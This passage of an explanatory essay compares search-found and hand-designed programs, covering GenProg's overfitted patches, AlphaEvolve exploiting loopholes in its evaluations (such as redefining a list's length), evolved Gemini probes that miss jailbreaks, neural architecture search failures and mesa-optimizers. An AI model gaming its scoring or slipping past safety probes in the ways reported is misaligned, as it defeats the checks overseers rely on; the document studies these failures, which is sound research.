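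Early figures for GenProg were also too optimistic. Its developers reported in 2012 that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in C programs, meaning that the patched programs passed their tests. A later analysis accepted the repairs as correct for only 2 of the 105 bugs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), which recounts this dispute, tested a Java version of GenProg on 224 real bugs and judged that it had correctly repaired 5, including 4 that no other tool in the comparison repaired. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, describe GenProg mainly as proof that a computer could generate useful patches for real programs.

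These counts depend on a partly subjective judgment about whether a patch is correct. Smith and colleagues used a second set of tests instead.

### Two sets of tests for 998 faulty programs

The faulty programs came from a beginners' C course with about 200 students. The six assignments were small, such as finding the median of three numbers, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, so the records held 998 different faulty versions as well as each student's final version.

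Each assignment had two independent sets of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one set from the written requirements. A program called KLEE generated most of the other set by looking for inputs that would exercise every branch of the instructor's solution.

Smith and colleagues gave GenProg the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They tried to repair each version 20 times with all of the instructor's tests and 20 times with each of three smaller samples of them. GenProg found at least one patch for 466 versions. Every patch passed all the tests used to select it, but on the generated tests, which the researchers had held out, the median patch passed only 75.0% and the average was 68.7%.

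Patches selected on more of the instructor's tests did better on held-out tests. But if a program already passed most of its tests before the repair, GenProg was about as likely to break something as to fix it.

Evolution does not seem to be the cause. Smith and colleagues also tested TrpAutoRepair, a tool that tries single random changes without a population or inheritance. Its median patch also passed 75.0% of the held-out tests, and its patches averaged 72.1%. Both tools accept the first patch that passes every test they have, and such patches are often wrong, as Long and Rinard found when they counted incorrect repairs.

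This failure is overfitting, because the held-out tests checked the same assignments under the same conditions. It is not goal misgeneralization, since a program that finds a median has no goal.

### One bug, two patches

One student's program for finding the median of three numbers returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. It passed six of the instructor's seven tests and five of the six generated ones. Smith and colleagues used this program to show what happens when GenProg selects patches on the generated tests instead, and the instructor's tests are used to check the result.

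One resulting patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. Given 6, 2 and 8, for example, it returned 8 instead of the median, 6. Only one of the generated tests, with the numbers 2, 0 and 1, had a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happened to be the median. The patched program passed all six generated tests but failed two of the instructor's, one more than before the repair.

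A second run of GenProg, on the same program and tests but with different random choices, added an instruction to return the third number if neither of the others qualified as the median. Smith and colleagues consider this result reasonable but object to the program's checks for equal numbers. Those checks are harmless, because if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. The second patch therefore gives the right answer for any three numbers. Across the two runs, the search produced one correct program and one that was worse than the original, and gave both the same score.

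Across all the assignments, patches selected on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches selected on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. The generated tests covered every branch of a correct solution, but this did not guarantee they would expose the mistakes in an incorrect one. For the program that computes a median, three of the six generated tests contained repeated numbers.

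Smith and colleagues also let several patches for the same bug vote on each answer. Voting would help if the patches made independent mistakes, but GenProg's patches were too similar for voting to make a significant difference.

### The students' own repairs

The students overfitted too, as their final versions often failed some of the held-out tests when Smith and colleagues ran them. The paper plots these results without percentages and is inconsistent about who did slightly better. The text puts both tools below the students on average, but the chart's caption gives GenProg a small lead. In an earlier technical report by Smith and colleagues, which used 956 of the faulty programs, GenProg had the better average and the students had the better median.

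The published comparison found no statistically significant difference between the students and either tool. A large gap would probably have shown up among so many programs, but a smaller one could have been missed. The students' results varied more than the tools' did.

It is less clear whether the students represent design or search. They were designers in that they had written requirements and the course taught them to understand these first, then design, write and test. But after each submission, the grading system showed them only how many tests they had passed, and their grade was proportional to that number. A student who changes a "less than" sign and resubmits to see whether the count goes up is running a search by hand. Smith and colleagues note that beginners' methods range from structured reasoning to random search.

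The comparison was also slightly uneven. GenProg's figures include only the programs it patched, about 60% of those it tried, and it started from code a student had already written. But the students could rewrite a program completely, as the author of the faulty median program did, while GenProg could only rearrange the existing code.

The study therefore compares an automatic search with a mixture of beginners' design and manual search. It suggests that people graded by a test score overfit it about as much as an algorithm does. It provides little evidence about experienced engineers who can explain their code and think of cases that the tests omit.

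### Evolution with a language model

GenProg deletes and copies code at random, without using any knowledge of what programmers usually do. In *LLM-guided evolution*, a large language model writes the changes instead. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). It matched the best known results on most and improved on several.

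According to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple initial program and an evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot change. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the higher-scoring programs found so far.
2. It puts them into a prompt for the language model, along with the problem description and any advice from the user.
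3. The language model writes a modified program.
4. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it, and high scorers become material for later prompts.

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no loops of three or four links. A conventional search would add and remove links at random. AlphaEvolve can instead evolve a program that builds the network. More often, Georgiev and colleagues used it to evolve a program that searches for the network within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scored the program by the best network it found.

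If the user wants only the network, it doesn't matter whether the program that found it would also work for 60 points, because anyone can check the network directly by counting its links and looking for short loops. Held-out tests are needed when the user wants the program itself, to run on other cases.

### What the language model contributes

A language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, so the changes it proposes are usually sensible. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions. They also suggest that searching among programs favours simple, structured solutions, because many elegant mathematical objects have short descriptions in code. The search can favour loopholes for the same reason, since they often have short descriptions too.

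The search also gets information from the prompt that is not in the score. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small point sets of a certain kind, and at first it found only mediocre ones. When they told it how small a set was known to be possible, without saying how to build one, it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the known size, although the scoring function had not changed. AlphaEvolve also consistently did better when the user was an expert in the problem.

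For some problems, Georgiev and colleagues wanted a program that worked for every size. One of these concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In the version they studied, coordinates are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime number p, and the aim is to use as few points as possible. They scored each program by the average size of its sets, adjusted for p, over many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

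p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. This slightly improved on the best previous result.

A finite number of tests could not establish that the construction works for all such primes. The researchers therefore gave AlphaEvolve's constructions to Deep Think, another Google system, which produced proofs and derived formulas for the constructions' sizes. In one case, a third system called AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it themselves. One of Flint's readers had raised the possibility of trusting a search result because it comes with a proof. That worked here because the problem has an exact definition of success.

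Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve could do better at finding programs that worked for a wide range of problem sizes when they showed it earlier solutions only for small sizes. They think this encouraged more fundamental ideas.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve experiments

Exploits continued even with sensible proposals. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in the evaluation. For example, a problem might require a function that is never negative. The evaluation can check only finitely many points, so a function that dips below zero between them can still score well. In other cases the evaluation relied on answers from a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited that model's mistakes.

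Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call exploits a frequent failure pattern. One participant reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and redefined its length. An evaluation that measured such a list would then have received whatever number the program supplied. AlphaEvolve had to leave the evaluation function unchanged, and it did, but it changed something the function relied on.

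GenProg could hardly have done this, since it can only delete and copy code already in the program. Knowledge of human programming therefore seems to widen the range of both exploits and genuine solutions. The example doesn't show whether the language model meant to deceive anyone. It may just have proposed many odd variations, and the search kept the one that scored well.

The researchers had added two safeguards before this study. Users could quickly test the initial program and evaluation function and look at pictures of the results. A second AI system read the setup and warned of loopholes that the developers had seen before. It caught common ones, but exploits still often appeared during evolution, and one participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

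The mathematicians usually found these problems by looking at the objects that the evolved programs produced, and rarely by reading the programs, which could be thousands of lines long. They then changed the evaluation and started again, using their knowledge of the purpose, which the score did not capture. Bäuerle and colleagues do not say what share of the experiments contained an exploit, so their study cannot show whether a language model makes exploits more or less common than random changes do.

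### Evolved and hand-designed probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) directly compared evolved and hand-designed programs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They wanted to detect people who ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. Checking every request with a second language model is expensive, so they built *probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers Gemini computes internally while processing a prompt.

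The researchers started with an attention probe, which gives each fragment of the prompt a score and takes a weighted average. In a prompt as long as several books, a short harmful request can barely change this average. The researchers designed several alternatives by hand and selected one that averages the scores within each stretch of ten fragments and uses the highest average. They also gave AlphaEvolve the attention probe as its initial program, and AlphaEvolve produced and scored about 2,500 designs.

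The search score was a weighted error rate on one collection of prompts. It did not include harmless long prompts or jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For the final test, the researchers deliberately chose new prompts that differed in kind from those used in training and selection. The test therefore measured how well the probes worked under new conditions as well as whether they had overfitted.

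| Error on the final test | Original attention probe | Evolved probe | Hand-designed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (weighted) | 3.53% | 2.53% | 2.64% |
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.88% | 4.76% | 3.03% |
| False alarms on harmless long prompts | 0.0% | 1.72% | 1.23% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.40% | 11.28% | 2.41% |
| Attacks missed when Gemini rewrote them as stories | 43.39% | 27.61% | 42.46% |

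The evolved probe had a lower overall error than the original, but the improvement was smaller than expected from its search score. Kramár and colleagues attribute this partly to luck. A probe's training starts from random numbers, some of which work better than others, and the search had favoured designs that happened to get good ones, an example of the selection of errors described earlier. Training each design from several random starts reduced the problem.

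Overall, the evolved and hand-designed probes tied. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their results, the hand-designed probe came out ahead 51% of the time. One reason may be that the two are alike, since AlphaEvolve also came to use the highest score in a prompt instead of an average, although its final design added complicated parts around this.

Evolved probes can do badly on tests that the search score leaves out, such as detecting known jailbreaks. The original probe missed very few of these, and the hand-designed probe missed only slightly more. The final evolved probe missed 11.28%, and another from earlier in the same run missed 42.28%. However, the evolved probe was better at detecting attacks rewritten as stories, which the search score also left out. Hand design can produce the same weakness, since a basic hand-designed probe missed 70.48% of the known jailbreaks. The individual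 results have no error bars, so small differences may mean nothing.

Missing a disguised attack is a capability failure for a probe, because a probe maps a prompt to a score and does not pursue any goal.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt that generated jailbreaks for their tests. In early runs, some jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the computers running the model. The evaluation counted a missing response as a successful attack, much as GenProg's evaluation had accepted a program that slept forever. The researchers changed the score to count a missing response as a failure.

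### How much does evolution add?

The gains reported for LLM-guided evolution also depend on how many times researchers run each method. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary methods on five tasks, running each method 40 times per task, while most studies run a method one to three times. On a task about planning data transfers, the method that ranked last when judged on a single run ranked first when judged on the best of 40.

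In another task, the programs had to schedule 300 database transactions so that they would finish as quickly as possible. One method produced a program that scored 21,277, more than four times as high as any previous result, but it scheduled only 3 of the transactions. The evaluation checked that the transactions in the schedule were in a valid order, but not that all 300 were there. An empty list passed as sorted for the same reason. The best program from a second method left out about 45 transactions. The best from the third scheduled all 300 and scored 4,386.

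Only 2 of the first method's 40 runs ended with the extreme exploit, so a study with one run would probably have missed it. Running more searches and keeping the best result made selecting the exploit more likely.

In a follow-up, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same researchers compared evolution with a much simpler procedure, in which they asked the language model for 8,000 separate programs, showing it only the task description each time, and kept the best. Many earlier studies had made a similar comparison with equal numbers of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so the model processes about six times as much text for each new candidate. Oved and colleagues instead gave both procedures the same total amount of text. They also disqualified programs that exploited the score.

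Evolution's advantage was then 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. It was between 23% and 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem, where a good arrangement of points can be improved many times. On the scheduling task, the method that had seemed five times as good as simple sampling was only 2% better.

These figures are for one small model, GPT-5 mini, and evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. With another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on three of the tasks was 30%, so the benefit varies with the model as well as the task.

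On most of the tasks, GPT-5 mini could write a program nearly as good as the evolved one without seeing any earlier attempt. Much of the evolved programs' quality may therefore come from what the model had already learned, including from code that people designed. The comparison does not show how evolution or simple sampling would fare against a human designer, because simple sampling is also a search that keeps the highest-scoring program.

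## Do automatically searched neural networks fail differently from hand-designed ones?

When AlphaEvolve designed probes for Gemini, it chose each probe's layout, and ordinary training then set the weights. Researchers have divided the work the same way for much larger networks. A network's layout, or architecture, is the arrangement of its layers, the operation each one performs and the connections between them. People usually design it by hand, but in *neural architecture search* a program chooses it.

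Searched and "hand-designed" networks differ only in how their layouts were chosen, because gradient descent finds the weights in both. A layout has no goal and can only affect what the network learns in training. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adversarial Robustness* that experts typically arrive at layouts by trial and error, so even the layout of a hand-designed network is not purely designed.

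### How architecture search works

People first decide which network layouts the search may consider. Many searches build the network from copies of a small unit called a cell, so they only need to lay out one or two cells. A cell is a few points joined by connections, and the search picks an operation for each connection. The operation might be a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. One widely used search space contains about 10¹⁸ layouts.

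The search can use an evolutionary algorithm, reinforcement learning or gradient descent. With any of these, fully training every candidate would take too much computation, so the search needs a less computationally intensive way to estimate how good each layout would be.

DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced in 2018, made a search about as cheap as training a single network. Instead of picking one operation for a connection, it runs all of them and mixes their outputs. Each operation o has a number α_o that sets its share:

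output = Σ_o [exp(α_o) / Σ_o′ exp(α_o′)] · o(input)

The shares add up to 1. A small change in α changes the output smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust the layout in the same way as the weights. The researchers divide their images into a training set and a validation set, and the search then has two levels:

- choose the layout α that minimises L_valid(w*(α), α)
- where w*(α) is the set of weights w that minimises L_train(w, α).

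DARTS searches for the layout that works best on the validation images when its weights are the best ones for the training images. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the network after every change to the layout, so DARTS instead alternates between one small update to the weights and one to the layout. When the search ends, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares, and the researchers train the resulting network from scratch.

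The search therefore scores a mixture of operations with partly trained weights, but the researchers want a separate network with one operation per connection.

### Layouts full of skip connections

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on several small search spaces, most of them subsets of its usual one, which should have made the task easier. In one space, each connection could be either a convolution or a skip connection. In another, it could be either a convolution or "noise", an operation that replaces its input with random numbers.

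The search method DARTS filled most of its cells with skip connections. When the available operations included noise, it selected noise for five of the eight operations in a cell, which no engineer would do. After retraining, these networks misclassified 6.95% of test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Stopping the search early reduced the error to 4.17%.

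They also made a search space with only 81 layouts and evaluated all of them in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to it, but after about 40 passes through the data its choices began to worsen. The usual remedy of stopping when validation error rises doesn't work here, because the search minimises that error and it didn't rise as the choices got worse.

Zela and colleagues noticed that the validation loss curved more sharply around the chosen α as the search went on. Discarding all but the strongest operations is a move away from the best mixture, and at a sharp minimum even a small move can raise the loss a lot. Across 24 layouts from one search space, sharpness and final test error had a correlation of 0.867. Stopping the search at a rapid rise in sharpness improved the results in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset.

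Sharpness may only be a symptom, however. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) found good layouts even though sharpness grew during the search. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, suspect that skip connections, which can start with a small share of the mixture and still come to dominate it, have an unfair advantage. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train, so they may help the mixture without being much use in the final network. *DARTS-* added a separate skip connection to provide this help, so that the operations could compete more equally. This explanation would fit a result in *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), where a search with a deeper mixture chose skip connections for as many as 16 of 16 operations.

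Zela and colleagues describe the problem as overfitting to the validation images. But accuracy sometimes dropped as soon as they discarded the weaker operations, even though the weights and images stayed the same. That part of the failure is closer to specification exploitation, because the mixture of operations scored well and the network the researchers wanted could not match it.

### Tasks other than ordinary images

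Researchers developed most of these search methods on ordinary photographs. *NAS-Bench-360* (Tu, Khodak and colleagues, 2021) tested how well they work elsewhere, using ten tasks from different fields. On each task, it compared an improved version of DARTS with a Wide ResNet, a standard hand-designed image network. The Wide ResNet's layout stayed the same, but an automatic procedure tuned its training settings for as long as DARTS took to search and retrain. The comparison also included networks that experts had designed for the particular task. The table gives the errors for five tasks, each on its own scale.

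| Task | Tuned Wide ResNet | DARTS | Expert network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ordinary images | 23.4% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Classify images projected onto a sphere | 75.5% | 48.2% | 67.4% |
| Predict the flow of a fluid | 0.066 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Predict distances within a protein | 3.84 | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Find cosmic rays in telescope images | 0.251 | 0.229 | 0.127 |

DARTS beat the Wide ResNet on every task here except ordinary images, and it beat the experts on two. It had the best median rank of the general-purpose methods over all ten tasks. But it failed badly at recognising hand gestures from muscle signals, with an error of 17.7%, compared with 7.3% for the tuned Wide ResNet and 6.8% for one with default settings. Tu and colleagues also call its result on a sound-recognition task catastrophically poor.

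DARTS searched for a new layout on each task, so these are failures of the search method, not of a layout moved to new conditions. People had designed that method, and these tasks were outside the conditions they designed it for.

Tu and colleagues tested whether layouts that do well on one task also do well on others. They trained all 15,625 layouts in a small search space on the gesture and fluid tasks, and compared the rankings with existing results for ordinary images. Layouts that did well on one set of ordinary images usually did well on another. But their rankings on ordinary images had no correlation with their rankings on gestures or fluids, so using ordinary images to choose a layout would not help with either task.

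The Wide ResNet, which people designed for photographs, had a similar problem. It did well on gestures, but its error on fluid flow was about eight times that of the expert network, which used operations suited to fluids. People can also help a search by building knowledge of the task into the space of layouts. AMBER's search space included the larger filters useful for one-dimensional data such as DNA sequences. On three such tasks, it improved on the default Wide ResNet by a median of 20%. It also did better than DARTS on them, even though it used an older search algorithm.

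### The ImageNet retest

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examines a milder change of conditions. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers had compared networks on the same test images for years. Recht and colleagues made a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels.

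They didn't set out to compare searched and hand-designed layouts, but they tested both. Each loss below is in percentage points.

| Network | Layout | Original test | New test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet, large | Searched | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet, large | Searched | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| SENet-154 | Hand-designed | 81.3% | 70.5% | 10.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Hand-designed | 80.4% | 69.7% | 10.7 |
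| NASNet, mobile | Searched | 74.0% | 60.8% | 13.2 |
| Inception v2 | Hand-designed | 74.0% | 61.2% | 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | Hand-designed | 74.4% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| MobileNet v1 | Hand-designed | 71.0% | 57.4% | 13.6 |

The large searched networks lost no more accuracy than the best hand-designed ones, and they still had the highest scores on the new test. The small searched networks seem to have lost slightly more than hand-designed networks of similar accuracy. But another published version of the mobile NASNet lost only 12.5 points, so a difference of less than a point means little. MobileNet, a hand-designed network also meant for phones, lost the most of all the neural networks. Small size may therefore matter more than whether the layout was searched or designed by hand.

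On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a searched network lost 6.6 points, while hand-designed networks of similar accuracy lost between 6.5 and 8.0.

Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of tuning on the same images had caused overfitting. Networks that scored higher on the original test generally lost less accuracy on the new one. With overfitting, successive gains on the original test should have brought smaller and smaller gains on the new one. The networks probably lost accuracy because the new images were slightly harder. When the researchers instead used the photographs that workers most often matched to their labels, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

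### Deliberately altered images

In one comparison, Devaguptapu and colleagues found that automatically searched networks did much worse than hand-designed ones against adversarial examples. These are images with changes too small for people to notice, calculated to make a network give the wrong answer. None of the networks had seen such images in training.

On CIFAR-10, the searched networks classified about 97% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 94% for the hand-designed networks. They were also at least as robust as most of the hand-designed networks against a simple attack that changes the image in a single step. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recalculates the most damaging direction each time. Under this attack, the hand-designed networks classified 20% to 26% of images correctly, but the searched ones classified only 3% to 11% correctly.

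To find out whether the search space or the search itself was responsible, the researchers also built networks from random cells in the DARTS space. These averaged 14.5% accuracy under the strong attack, while three networks that searches had selected from the same space scored between 7% and 10%. The search improved accuracy on ordinary images by about 1.5 points but apparently reduced robustness, much as the optimised forests burned badly when the sparks fell in different places. But the 14.5% average comes from only four runs, which varied widely.

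Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks are more robust on larger and harder tasks, but their results don't consistently support this. In a test on 102 kinds of flower, DARTS did better under the strong attack than four of the five hand-designed networks. On ImageNet, the most robust networks came from the EfficientNet family, which enlarges a searched layout according to a systematic rule. The researchers used existing trained networks where they could, so some of the differences may come from how the networks were trained.

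How networks are trained strongly affects whether the layouts that do best on ordinary images also do best under attack. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used *adversarial training*, which includes attacked images in the training data, on all 6,466 distinct layouts in a small search space. The layouts ranked almost the same on ordinary CIFAR-10 images as under a strong attack, with a correlation of 0.985, compared with only 0.322 when the same layouts were trained in the ordinary way.

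When candidates were adversarially trained, a search could find a robust layout without scoring any of them on attacked images. One method that scored the trained candidates on ordinary images found layouts that averaged 47.8% accuracy under the strong attack. Scoring them on attacked images raised the average to 48.1%, and the most robust layout in the search space reached 48.2%. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) also reports that, with adversarial training, searched layouts need not fall behind hand-designed ones as tasks get harder. Searching therefore probably doesn't have to produce the weakness that Devaguptapu and colleagues measured.

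### Searches that include a change of conditions

A search can also prepare for new conditions by scoring layouts on altered data. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, added a generator, a second network that changes the training images while trying to keep each one in its original class. The search and the generator then work against each other:

min over α, max over G: L_valid(w*(α), α, G(x))

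The generator G learns to alter the images x to raise the loss, and the search looks for a layout α that keeps the loss low despite those changes.

They tested the method on photographs of animals and vehicles whose backgrounds and poses differed between training and testing.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (hand-designed), ordinary training | 75.2% |
| ResNet-18, best special training for new conditions | 82.7% |
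| Random layouts | 78.7% |
| DARTS | 79.6% |
| ISTA-NAS, another ordinary search | 83.6% |
| NAS-OoD | 85.2% |

Networks found by DARTS and ISTA-NAS performed better under the changed conditions than an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, although Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary searches overfit their training conditions. Random layouts also outperformed the ResNet-18, which suggests that part of the advantage came from the range of layouts people had chosen to search. Adding a penalty meant to encourage robustness made the ordinary searches' results worse, perhaps because the searches reduced the rest of the loss but barely reduced the penalty.

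A layout that a search selects for one change in conditions may not suit another. The layout that NAS-OoD found for vehicles, when trained to recognise fingerprints from unfamiliar phone sensors, was right 90.7% of the time, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18. A layout found specifically for fingerprints reached 98.8%, but layouts found for a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches did almost as well, at around 98%.

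*Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (Sugawara, Uchida and Shirakawa, 2026) scored layouts on data from the conditions the network would face. The training images had 40% label noise and 20 times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest. A small extra network set how much each example counted in training, and the search chose this network's layout using a few hundred correctly labelled images, balanced across classes.

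On CIFAR-10, the searched version reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for a conventional layout with one layer of 100 units. But the largest network in the search space reached 75.4% without any search, so almost half of the improvement could have come from size alone. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by more than a point, so the benefit of the search itself is uncertain.

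### The Lion optimiser

Researchers have also searched for optimisers, the rules that turn the slope of the loss into changes in a network's weights. Testing thousands of candidates on full-sized networks would take far too much computation, so an optimiser has to work in conditions very different from those of the search. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used evolution on small training tasks to find an optimiser called Lion.

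The search began with copies of AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimiser, written as a short program. Mutations inserted, deleted or altered single statements. Starting from a human design probably mattered, because the best of more than 2 million random programs the researchers tried was much worse than AdamW.

Evaluating a candidate program took up to 20 minutes on one chip, but the tasks the researchers cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger. They therefore checked the evolving programs on a task about 500 times larger than the one used for scoring. At some point in each run, performance on the larger task began to fall while scores on the small task kept rising, which they call *meta-overfitting*. This started early in about half of 50 runs, and runs where it started later tended to produce programs that worked better on the larger task.

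Chen and colleagues tested the most promising programs in stages to select ones that would still work at full size. A program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger than the original before they tried it on a task 100 times larger.

They also simplified the winner. About 70% of the statements in an evolved program typically had no effect on its output, and software removed these automatically. The researchers then worked through the rest by hand. They deleted two functions after finding that performance was just as good without them. Three other statements squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, which leaves only its sign. What remained was a short rule:

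- u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
- w ← w − η(u + λw)
- m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here g is the current slope for a weight w, m is a running average of past slopes, η is the learning rate and λ sets how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. AdamW scales each weight's change separately, so it must store a second running average, which takes more memory.

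Simplifying the program was a form of factorization, the step that Flint says search leaves out, and it gave people a rule they could read and analyse. Earlier researchers had trained neural networks to act as optimisers, but Chen and colleagues note that these struggled on models much larger than those they were trained on. Lion worked on full-size models. It raised one image network's accuracy from 75.5% to 77.4% and in some cases matched AdamW's results with a fifth of the computing. Chen and colleagues do not separate the effects of the staged tests and the simplification, though they suspect that simpler programs generalise better.

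On some large text and captioned-image datasets, the difference between Lion and AdamW was not statistically significant. Lion's advantage over AdamW also shrinks when training uses heavily altered copies of the images or fewer than 64 examples per step. Lion needs a lower learning rate than AdamW because its steps are usually larger. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) adds that Lion's abrupt switch between moving up and moving down can prevent some models from settling on a solution, and describes a later variant that makes the switch gradual.

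*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, which suggests that Lion's main idea was not a fluke. The new optimiser gives more weight to recent slopes than Adam, the method on which AdamW is based. This may help mainly because each training run in the search lasted only 500 steps, and the paper recommends testing the optimiser on longer runs.

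## When an agent is produced by search, what determines its goal?

Unlike a network layout or a weight-update rule, an agent can have a goal, and so can misgeneralize it. The ways that goal can be wrong depend on how people made the agent. Suppose they want a robot that finds its way through a maze to a door.

### Where a wrong goal can enter

A programmer could build the robot around a planner, a program that compares possible routes and picks the one with the highest score. The programmer writes the scoring rule by hand, giving 1 to routes that end at a door and 0 to all others. If every door in the building is red, a careless programmer might instead give the point for reaching anything red. The planner would then head for a red fire extinguisher, which is specification exploitation. A correctly written rule stays correct when someone repaints the doors. The planner might still fail because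 its map is wrong, which would be a capability failure.

The robot could instead have a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, with the correct score as its reward. In an example from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), every door in training is red, so reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. After training, the network acts without using the reward, so it may go to red objects in a building with blue doors. This is goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. A badly written reward can also cause specification exploitation, as it can with the planner.

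A search can also choose the reward. Each candidate agent learns from its own internal reward during its lifetime, and an outer search keeps the agents with the highest fitness.

| Arrangement | Where a wrong goal can enter | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a hand-written objective | The written objective | Specification exploitation |
| Policy trained on a reward | The written reward | Specification exploitation |
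| | What the network learns from a correct reward | Goal misgeneralization |
| Agent with an evolved internal reward | The fitness function | Specification exploitation |
| | An internal reward that matched fitness only during the search | Goal misgeneralization |
| | What the agent learns from its internal reward | Goal misgeneralization |

Real planners often contain learned parts, so the first row describes them only approximately. If the robot recognises doors with a classifier trained only on red ones, "door" in the written objective may in effect mean "red thing".

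Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that gives feedback only on behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather using a station's measurements, and its developers check the answers against the same measurements. An AI that reports its own best guess and one that predicts which answer the developers will accept can receive identical feedback. If the wind gauge later jams, and the AI detects this but its developers don't, the two AIs may give different answers.

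The theorem applies to evolution as much as to gradient descent. But like the lemma about ambiguous training, it assumes that the search method doesn't favor any agent over others that perform equally well. Real search methods do favor some, and this helps determine which goal an agent ends up with.

### Optimisers that a search finds

Hubinger and colleagues focus on searches that produce an optimiser, which they define as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The maze planner fits this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in very well, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

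Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. It might produce a network that also works by searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimizer*, or learned optimiser. The programmers write the objective that training uses to score the network, but they don't write the separate objective that such a network uses to score its plans.

A simple model shows why training might favour such networks. Suppose the agent will meet N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has a total of P bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The network can do x bits of searching for itself each time it acts, but producing a network that can do this uses up f(x) bits of training. The optimisation available for each situation is

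(P − f(x))/N + x

Training must spread its effort over all N kinds of situation, whereas the network can direct all of its own search at the situation it is in. For example, if P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², then with 10 kinds of situation the best x is 5 bits out of a total of about 1,000, so the network's own search supplies under 1% of the total. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50 bits out of a total of 125, or 40%.

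A preference for short solutions can have the same effect. A list of every turn in one long maze may take more space than a general method for finding a path. A search that favours short programs might therefore produce one that can solve any maze, even if it was trained on only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned optimisers to be more likely in large networks, in networks that can store intermediate results, and in tasks that involve predicting people, who plan ahead. They expect narrow tasks and limits on running time to make them less likely.

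Search can find a learned optimiser, however useful, only if small improvements lead to it. But a search algorithm may do no good until much of it is in place, as with legs, which Sims's falling creatures never evolved.

If the learned optimiser plans perfectly, its relationship to training is

- θ* = the weights θ that maximise O_base(π_θ)
- π_θ = the policy π that maximises O_mesa(π | θ)

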